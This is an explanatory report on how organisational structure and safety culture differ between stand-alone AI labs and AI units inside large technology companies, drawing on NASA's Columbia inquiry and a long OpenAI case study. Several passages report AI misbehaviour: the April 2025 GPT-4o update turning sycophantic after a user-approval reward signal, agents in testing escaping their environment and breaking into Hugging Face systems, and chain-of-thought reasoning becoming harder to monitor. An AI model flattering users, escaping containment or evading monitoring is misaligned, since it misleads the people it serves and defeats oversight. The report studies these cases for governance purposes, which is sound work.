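# Organisational structure and culture in stand-alone AI labs and in the AI units of large technology companies

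## Two kinds of AI developer, and how structure can affect safety

A handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Some, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, do little else. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by a group of people who had left OpenAI. Other frontier models come from units of much larger firms. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta runs its AI lab alongside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. All four have a safety function, meaning the staff who test models for dangers, design safeguards and advise on release, whatever their team is called. The companies differ in who manages these staff, who has to listen to them, and how much the company loses by delaying a release.

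An AI-first lab is a company founded to develop advanced AI, with no older business to support. An AI unit is a division or subsidiary that develops AI inside a company with other large businesses. The parent is usually a platform company, a large firm that earns most of its income from services such as search, social media, cloud computing or software.

OpenAI and Anthropic are AI-first labs. Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and the Qwen team at the Chinese firm Alibaba are AI units. Other developers are harder to classify. DeepMind was an AI-first lab in London until Google bought it in 2014, and Elon Musk's xAI was independent until SpaceX absorbed it. Microsoft has its own lab but also sells OpenAI's models. DeepSeek, in China, fits neither type well because it has no older product to protect but grew out of a hedge fund that funds it. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks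 from AI*, called the boundary blurry, citing DeepMind's parent company and OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft.

The two types of developer may also be growing more alike. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 commentary, argues that AI-first labs are gradually adopting the habits of big technology companies, because only a firm that looks normal to investors can raise the money for the next model.

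### Four routes from structure to safety

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) argues from safety engineering that design choices in the model cannot secure safety alone, because safety depends on how the model, the people around it and the rules they work under fit together. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists organisational failures such as neglecting safety research, letting a model leak and suppressing staff concerns. A developer's structure plausibly affects all of this through what its funding depends on, who the safety function reports to, who can delay a release, and whether staff can speak up without harm to themselves.

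An AI-first lab funds its next model with sales of the current one and with investors' money, and a late launch hurts both. An AI unit can draw on its parent's profits, which should make it easier to delay a launch. But a rich parent may still rush. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes how Boeing, an old company with many other products, suppressed safety work on the 737 MAX under business pressure.

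A reporting line is the chain of managers above a team, who set its budget, priorities and promotions. If the head of safety reports to the executive who promised the launch date, every objection goes first to the person with the most reason to dislike it. Reporting to the chief executive or the board avoids this, though they are further from the work and may understand the objection less well. An AI unit in a large technology company has an extra layer of management above it, so even a sympathetic unit head may answer to people whose main concern is advertising or cloud sales.

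A safety team's advice has more influence when the company has a release gate, a point at which a named person or body can delay or refuse the release of a model. But a company can have a gate in its policy and still approve every model. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) therefore list release gates and the power to override them among the things internal auditors should check. They found little evidence that outside checks on frontier developers extended beyond particular technical claims to how the companies govern themselves.

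These measures help only if someone reports the problem. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes internal auditors, independent of senior management, as a contact point for whistleblowers, but notes that senior management can capture the auditors too. Staff at AI-first labs often have much of their wealth in their employer's shares, which makes a public dispute with the company expensive for them. A worried researcher at a platform company may be able to change departments, which is safer for the researcher but makes the people who need to hear the concern less likely to hear it.

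### Independence and access: the lesson of Columbia

NASA, the American space agency, had these problems long before AI companies did, and outside investigators documented them. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

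Part of the trouble was that the shuttle programme paid the people who were supposed to check it, because its managers bought safety services from the safety offices at NASA's centres. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center advised the programme on safety and also ran a safety review of it for headquarters, and so was expected to review their own work independently. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, an inquiry had already asked for a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and left safety work dependent on the budgets of other programmes.

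The board proposed an independent technical authority that would set technical requirements, alone grant exceptions to them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted in Warwick's report for the aviation news site Flightglobal.

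Independence also has a drawback, because people outside a programme see less of it. The board described safety staff who had to choose between rubber-stamping the engineers' work and trying to win an argument in a meeting where "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability". Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld argue in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that safety staff need independence from project management, but not from engineering. They also need a direct link to decision-makers and open channels to most of the organisation. At most NASA centres the safety engineers sat within quality assurance, which other engineers held in low regard, and this separation from engineering limited their influence on design.

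Too much closeness between safety staff and the shuttle programme also did damage. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe how a safety review panel that NASA set up in 1981, with members from the safety organisations, gradually lost its independence. The shuttle programme first asked for some of its staff to advise the panel. A few years later they were members, and then they began to lead it. By 2000 they outnumbered the safety engineers, one of them held the chair, and the programme office had taken responsibility for the panel.

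NASA did create a technical authority, and NASA (2013) described it as a "check-and-balance model" meant to ensure that technical concerns from any level get an answer. It was not certain that the arrangement would last. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, built a computer simulation of it at an early stage. They noticed that the senior experts who held the authority's powers had their own budgets and managers, but the "trusted agents" who gave them information also worked on the projects under review, so the authority was only partly independent.

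The team ran the simulation 200 times, varying its assumptions by up to 30 percent. In more than three quarters of the runs, the safety authority kept risk low for a long period. In the others it started well, lost credibility because it lacked staff, resources or support, and could not recover even when accidents led to renewed funding. The inputs came from interviews, accident reports and the researchers' own knowledge of NASA, so the proportions have little value as forecasts. The simulation is more useful for showing how an authority can lose its effectiveness, and the team concluded that difficulty recruiting the best people is a warning sign.

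AI companies face the same trade-off. A tester who sits with the training team sees early versions of a model and hears about odd results, but depends on those colleagues' goodwill. A tester in a separate department or another company can be blunter but may get the model late. Gomez and colleagues add that each extra person with deep technical access increases the risk of a valuable model leaking, which NASA's safety staff had less reason to worry about. They suggest a mix in which a chief auditor inside the company brings in outside specialists and gives different people different levels of access.

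### Ideas from other dangerous industries

Much of the vocabulary for judging AI companies comes from accidents in other fields. The term "safety culture", which means the shared habits that decide whether people raise dangers and whether leaders act on them, spread from the nuclear industry's inquiries into the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. NASA's handling of damage to the space shuttle Columbia is an example of a bad safety culture. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the damaged area and managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that could have proved it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought a healthy organisation would have demanded proof that the shuttle was safe. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue that regulators should likewise require developers of high-risk AI to prove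 that it is safe.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a scale of safety cultures from safety engineering. The lowest level is a "pathological" culture of blame and denial, followed by reactive, bureaucratic and proactive cultures. The highest is a "generative" culture, whose members look for hidden faults before they cause an incident. The paper advises auditors to look beyond written policies to what people do. The written policies can also be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave eight of twelve AI companies 10 percent or less for risk culture.

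A high-reliability organisation is one that runs a dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. American researchers including Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Karl Weick developed the idea from the late 1980s. The Columbia board's favourite example was the US Navy's reactor programme, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its leaders asked for minority opinions, and when there were none, they held management responsible for examining the issue critically. They had also taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of their people, while NASA was not using its past accidents to train new engineers.

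Researchers disagree about how widely such examples apply. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the conclusions of high-reliability research have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. An older rival school, normal accident theory, holds that complexity makes some accidents inevitable. The Columbia board thought that high-reliability research described the culture NASA ought to have, and that normal accident theory explained why extra layers of protection sometimes add to the danger.

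The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch Challenger, coined "normalisation of deviance" for the way an organisation comes to accept a fault as normal because it has not yet led to disaster. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years before the loss of Columbia, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance matter. The equivalent in an AI company might be a team that skips a safety test once to meet a deadline, sees no ill effect, and then skips it routinely.

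The three lines of defence are a scheme for dividing responsibility for risk. The first line is operational managers, who are responsible for the risks they take. The second is risk and compliance staff, who help and challenge those managers. The third is internal auditors, who check the other two lines and report to the board. Schuett tentatively traces the scheme to banking circles around 2000, and its popularity to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. By 2015, three quarters of respondents in a survey of internal auditors reported that their organisation used it. Schuett found no good study of whether it works.

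The scheme can fail. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The department explained the danger away by changing assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Critics of the scheme would expect this of second-line risk staff who work too close to the people making the profits.

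Schuett's application to AI treats the two types of developer differently. The large technology companies already had internal auditors in 2022, but these auditors paid little attention to what AI might do to society, so the companies had to "bring AI to internal audit". The smaller research labs usually had no internal auditors and had to "bring internal audit to AI". Schuett was also reluctant to treat technical safety teams as the second line, because such teams rarely regard risk management as their responsibility. This is a worry for AI-first labs, where outsiders may assume that somebody is checking launches because the lab employs many safety researchers.

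*Unsafe at any AUC* warns, under the heading "Culture is not an operating system", against treating such features as a list of things to adopt. Kroll and colleagues, one of whom works at Google, follow the sociologist Susan Silbey in arguing that engineers tend to treat culture as something they can install, when it grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power. Appointing an official critic, for instance, may do nothing. In experiments, a devil's advocate had little effect when the others saw the dissent as a procedural exercise. A critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Even then, Kroll and colleagues argue, it matters whether the organisation agreed beforehand to treat the objection as decisive.

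Kroll and colleagues give an example of such an agreement from the platform companies. Engineers who keep large online services running set an "error budget", an allowance of failure for each service. When failures use up the allowance, the engineers can hold back new features. Executives can usually overrule them, but the practice deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written post-mortem. It works partly because an unreliable service is bad for business. Where safety and profit conflict permanently, Kroll and colleagues expect that only outside pressure such as regulation will bind a company.

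### When a large company buys a small lab

An AI unit often starts as an acquisition. When a large firm buys a small technology company for its inventions, it has to coordinate the newcomers with everyone else to use those inventions, but leave the newcomers alone if it wants more. Zollo, Puranam and Singh (2006) call this the coordination-autonomy dilemma in *Organizing for innovation*. They found that folding the small company into the parent's structure made new products less likely immediately after the purchase, and also when the acquired company had never launched a product before. These effects disappeared as the acquired company's work matured. A summary from Penn State reports that immediate integration even improves innovation in the longer term, but advises against integrating while the acquired team is doing its most exploratory work.

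*Integrating Acquired Capabilities*, a 2009 study by Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri, finds that companies integrate the firms they acquire in order to coordinate work that is interdependent. They can do with less formal integration where the two groups already share enough common ground.

These studies are about innovation, and the findings quoted here include no measure of safety. Still, the trade-off between coordination and autonomy probably applies to safety too. A lab inside a big company can share its parent's security staff, lawyers and incident teams, but it may lose the power to decide when a model is ready. The dip in new products faded with time, but there is no particular reason to expect this loss to do the same.

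### An invented example: four days before launch

Two hypothetical companies each plan to launch a model on Friday. Each has a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Under both frameworks, a model that completes 60 percent of a set of tasks related to biological weapons needs stronger safeguards before release. On Monday, an evaluator at each company gets a result of 57 percent. A more careful run would take ten days and could easily come out above 60.

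In the AI-first lab, the evaluator tells the head of safety, and the chief executive knows by the evening because the launch is the company's main activity. The chief executive also decides whether to release the model. If the board has a safety committee, it may hear on Tuesday, or after the launch. A delay would hurt the whole company at once. Customers expect the model, a funding round closes at the end of the month, and the evaluator owns shares whose price depends on that round. But the lab also has a reason to wait, because its products share one reputation and a scandal over biological weapons would affect them all.

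In the AI unit, the test result passes through more layers of management. The evaluator tells the unit's head of safety, who tells the head of the unit. The parent company's lawyers and product reviewers approved the launch last week, based on a summary written before the test. Teams working on search, email and phone software have already built features on the model. By the time the result reaches the parent's chief executive, it may have been reduced to a line on a slide reading "below threshold", which is accurate but leaves out the detail. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same problem at NASA, where information lost detail at each step up the hierarchy.

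More people can stop this launch than the stand-alone lab's: the head of the unit, the lawyers, the product chiefs and the parent's chief executive. But each may assume that someone else is dealing with the problem. Schuett quotes critics of the three lines of defence, who say that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A delay would barely show in the parent's accounts, but it would hurt the head of the unit, who promised the product chiefs a Friday launch, and perhaps the head of safety, whose budget depends on the head of the unit.

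Small changes to the story reverse the comparison. If the AI-first lab had decided months earlier to repeat any test with a result within five points of the line, nobody would have to argue for a second run on Monday evening. If the AI unit's parent company feared losing search users to a rival's chatbot, a ten-day delay would no longer seem minor.

### What to ask, and what the answers rest on

We can conclude little from the type of company without knowing more about the developer. How did it begin, and what was its research for? Who funds it now? Who do the safety staff report to, and how early do they see a model? Who can stop a release, and has anyone ever done so? What happened to people who objected? The answers are relevant to decision quality, meaning how well a decision used what was known at the time, who had a say in it, and whether anyone corrected the errors. Decision quality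 is separate from the outcome, since a reckless launch can end harmlessly, as many Space Shuttle flights with foam damage did.

Good evidence on how structure affects safety is hard to get. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld remark that an accident investigation gives a view into an organisation that is normally impossible. Most of what the public knows about the inside of AI companies comes from leaks, departing staff and the companies' own statements, each of which has its own bias.

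Company statements include safety frameworks and system cards, the documents that report a model's safety tests. They are good evidence of what a company has promised but weaker evidence of how it behaves. For example, NASA's first briefings to the board investigating the Columbia shuttle accident described an agency in which any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem. The board found that this description did not reflect reality, though the people who gave the briefings may well have believed it.

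Former staff have first-hand knowledge, but people who leave over a dispute are not a representative sample of staff, and some cannot speak. Interconnects suggested in 2024 that OpenAI's strict non-disparagement contracts were hiding further disputes. Leaks show only what somebody chose to pass on. All these sources also over-represent conflict. If a safety team quietly persuades a chief executive not to go ahead with a launch, there may be nothing to leak and nobody with a reason to resign. An account of an internal dispute is more useful when it is clear who is speaking and how the company replied.

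## OpenAI: from nonprofit research lab to mass-market company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab with no product and no investors. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others announced it in December 2015, with the aim of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. Backers pledged $1 billion, but donors gave only about $130 million, and by 2019 the lab's leaders expected to need billions.

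In March 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm under the nonprofit's control. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors ran the structure and owed their duty to the mission. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where the mission and investors' interests might conflict. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer and had committed about $13 billion by 2023.

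These rules depended on the board being able to use its legal power to overrule the business. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made that power much harder to use. Within a year, OpenAI had around 100 million weekly users, and its staff held stakes worth a great deal of money.

### The board removes Sam Altman, and takes him back

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned. Nobody seriously disputed that the directors had the power to do this, and investors, including Microsoft, had no vote.

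The decision lasted five days. Microsoft, which had learned of it only minutes before the public did, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many were loyal to Altman, but they also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. On 21 November the directors agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

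The directors said little at the time. Toner made their case on a podcast in May 2024, saying that Altman had withheld or misrepresented information for years. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, did not know that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, and several times received inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In one such case, according to the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 book about Altman, he told directors that the joint OpenAI-Microsoft Deployment Safety Board had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved one. Sutskever had also compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of persistent lying. On this view, the board could not supervise a chief executive it had stopped believing, so the directors did not need to wait for an accident before acting.

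Critics of the board also have a good case, mostly about how it acted. The directors had not put the accusations to Altman or prepared staff or Microsoft, and they would not explain the dismissal to employees who asked. Sutskever later testified that much of the memo's material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of it with the people concerned. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the episode, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and Altman rejoined the board the same day.

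WilmerHale's finding does not fully rebut Toner's argument, because a chief executive who misinforms the board about safety processes is a safety problem even if no particular product is dangerous. But the directors made the decision badly, since they heard one side and had not planned for the most predictable reaction. They also had less power in practice than their legal documents gave them. A large company that dismisses the head of its AI unit can keep paying everyone else and offer them other work. OpenAI's value lay almost entirely in its staff and in investors' willingness to keep funding them, and both groups could leave.

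Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Taylor replied that the review had rejected the idea that safety concerns drove Altman's dismissal.

### The 2025 recapitalisation and what the nonprofit can now decide

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would have received shares but lost control of the business. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported one of the protests, an open letter in which former employees and independent experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. Both officials supervise charities, so OpenAI could not easily ignore them. In May 2025, after talks with their offices,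 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, removing the cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and staff and other investors held the rest. Despite its minority stake, the foundation controls the company through special rights to appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

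The foundation's Safety and Security Committee is OpenAI's strongest check on releases. The board created it in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee demand safety measures and halt a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. Kolter does not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see its safety information.

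Outsiders can't easily tell how the committee uses this power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a release to be delayed, but declined to say whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee then had four members, all with other work. Apart from Kolter, everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board, although OpenAI promised that within a year at least two directors would serve only on the foundation's board. The foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but it would face the same threats from staff and investors that reversed the 2023 dismissal, and much more money is now at stake.

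Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews test results and recommends what to do. Company leaders make the day-to-day decisions, and the board's safety committee oversees them. The version published in April 2025 also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment.

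### Safety teams that came and went

Kolter's committee can act only on what it is told, so it relies heavily on the employees who test the models, whom OpenAI has reorganised repeatedly.

The best-known team was Superalignment, which OpenAI announced in July 2023. Led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, it had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In the announcement, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years, to the problem of aligning superintelligence. The legal affairs site Lawfare describes the pledge more broadly, as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources. The announcement did not name the team as the recipient, so OpenAI could count other teams' work towards the pledge.

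Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over priorities had reached a breaking point. Leike also said that the Superalignment team had been struggling to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

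According to Lawfare, the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. A less damning possibility is that computing power was scarce, products needed it immediately, and a promise spread over four years was easy to put off. The Superalignment team could not get the computing power it needed from the executives who allocated it, even though it had a public commitment from the company and, for its first months, a board member as co-leader.

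More people left that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most work as well as people can. He had no evidence of a coordinated walkout and thought people were "individually giving up". Kokotajlo was a critic who had already resigned, and his estimate depends on which jobs count as AGI safety.

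Departing staff had also been signing contracts that barred them from criticising the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. After the press revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from the promise. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024. The team advised on how OpenAI and the rest of the world should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Brundage said that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for AGI, and wanted more freedom to publish. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, treated the resignation as one of a series. The newsletter Obsolete reported that OpenAI disbanded the team.

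OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which lasted from September 2024 to February 2026, mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public. Gizmodo described it as apparently the successor to Superalignment, but it was much smaller. Given its size and role, its closure probably mattered less for testing models than Superalignment's did. OpenAI described the closure as routine, and the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist.

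In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations, according to a *Wired* report cited by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

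Altman explained some of the departures by telling *The New Yorker* that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of traditional AI safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes the remark and notes that employees who left earlier had founded Anthropic over similar concerns. Such a mismatch could account for resignations by people from that tradition, but it does not explain why the teams themselves kept changing.

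### Does the Preparedness team still exist?

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to measure whether models could contribute to catastrophes, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. It moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in July 2024 without a public announcement, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025. By then several teams shared the work, a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

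In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale. Constantin (2026), summarising the report in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. The timing attracted attention because in July OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

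OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web. The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI's ability to improve itself, all of whom reported to Jain, whom it now called head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

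The two sides agree that specialists in different subjects now run the work, but disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. The disagreement matters because some dangers involve more than one subject. A model that is moderately good at both hacking and avoiding supervision may not worry anyone who looks at only one of those abilities. It would help to know who writes the combined assessment of a new model, how many people work on it, and whether Jain has time to read it critically while running the rest of safety.

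### Safety staff inside the research organisation

NASA's experience with separate safety engineers is one good reason to put safety staff inside research. Another is that many safety problems at an AI company begin in training, and somebody who sees only the finished model will find them late. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI until October 2026, helped investigate why the chain of thought in one family of the company's models had become harder to monitor. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and people can sometimes catch bad behaviour by reading it. An outside reviewer could measure the decline, but finding its cause takes knowledge of how the company trained the models.

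A joint organisation also makes one executive responsible for both progress and safety. Researchers then cannot dismiss safety as another department's problem, and a safety team does not have to persuade a rival manager to change the training.

The objection to the merger is that one executive must now settle disputes between the two, and may do so before the chief executive or the board hears about them. Glaese's title covers safety, but a research organisation is likely to judge its leaders largely on how capable the next model is. The merger puts safety staff close to engineering, as Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld recommended. Whether it leaves them enough independence depends on who sets the safety teams' budgets and whether a tester can raise a concern with someone above Glaese without damaging their career.

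Superalignment's history weakens the case for separate safety teams, because having its own name and leaders did not get the team computing power. Repeated reorganisation may do more harm than either keeping safety staff separate or putting them inside research, because each new head has to learn the job and win the trust of people who can delay a launch. Putting safety staff inside research seems defensible at OpenAI only if the Safety and Security Committee hears their disagreements directly, since it is the only body there with both some independence and the power to stop a release.

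### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, describes one bad release decision in unusual detail. In late April that year, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic, flattering users, agreeing with their doubts, encouraging their anger and endorsing impulsive plans. OpenAI said at the time that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

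The problem began in post-training, the stage in which a company adjusts a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. In part of this stage, a scoring system gives the model's answers ratings, called reward signals, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For this update OpenAI combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which tend to favour answers that agree with the user. Each change looked helpful alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

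Before the launch, OpenAI had these pieces of evidence:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who had conversations with the model said that it felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy.
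- There was no sycophancy test in the launch process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

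Testers with early access to the model raised concerns. But OpenAI treated the absence of a bad score as evidence of safety, even though it had no test that could have produced one. NASA's managers made a similar mistake over the damage to Columbia. The A/B test was misleading, since users could be expected to prefer a flattering model for a few days.

The Preparedness Framework was little help, because it covers severe harms such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. OpenAI had considered the update fairly minor and had planned to say little about it. Afterwards it promised to let problems with personality, deception, reliability or invented facts block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement rather than a measurement. It also promised to build sycophancy tests into the launch process, let volunteers try some models early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and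 announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

The account is limited because OpenAI wrote it and did not name the people who made the decision. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that users had been more likely to return daily to this version of the model, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's behaviour had warned about its tone. This reporting shows the commercial temptation more clearly than OpenAI's account does. Still, OpenAI corrected the error within days and explained it within about a week, when many companies would have blamed a technical fault.

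### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust that its work required.

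Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered a week later with an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking a story to the news site The Information about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra models, and say they acted within the company's norms at the time.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, and gave him this reason only orally and without details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been talking with people outside OpenAI about how AI companies could jointly commit to keeping their models monitorable. He says that senior leaders knew about this, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive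 details from what he shared. In the exit call, he says, OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

Wang's case is about an executive's email account. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages arrived in the same inbox as her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

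OpenAI denies that it was punishing critics. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also describes an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluators. Altman had promised them wider access in a commitment made on 12 September.

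OpenAI has not said publicly which rules the three broke or what information was involved, so nobody outside the company can check its claim. It may have legal reasons for its silence, or want to protect the people concerned. Achiam, who had left the company in July, discussed the case in a post quoted in 爱范儿's Chinese article *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal technical secrets, but he thought the kind of information mattered a great deal in judging such a severe response.

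The main disagreement is over how clear the rules were. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and staff were developing policies as they went along. Both could be partly right if OpenAI had clear general rules about confidential information but no settled procedure for an investigation that required sharing some of it. In that case, OpenAI may have had grounds to discipline someone and still have failed to tell staff what they could say to METR. The letter asks for written rules on working with outside safety organisations, which would be useful whoever is right about the dismissals.

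Earlier disputes followed a similar course. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher who had sent the board a memo about weak security after a serious incident. He says he received a formal warning for the memo, according to *OpenAI #8* by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI accused him of leaking information and said it had not dismissed him over his security concerns. In January 2026 it dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, and that she called the accusation "absolutely false".

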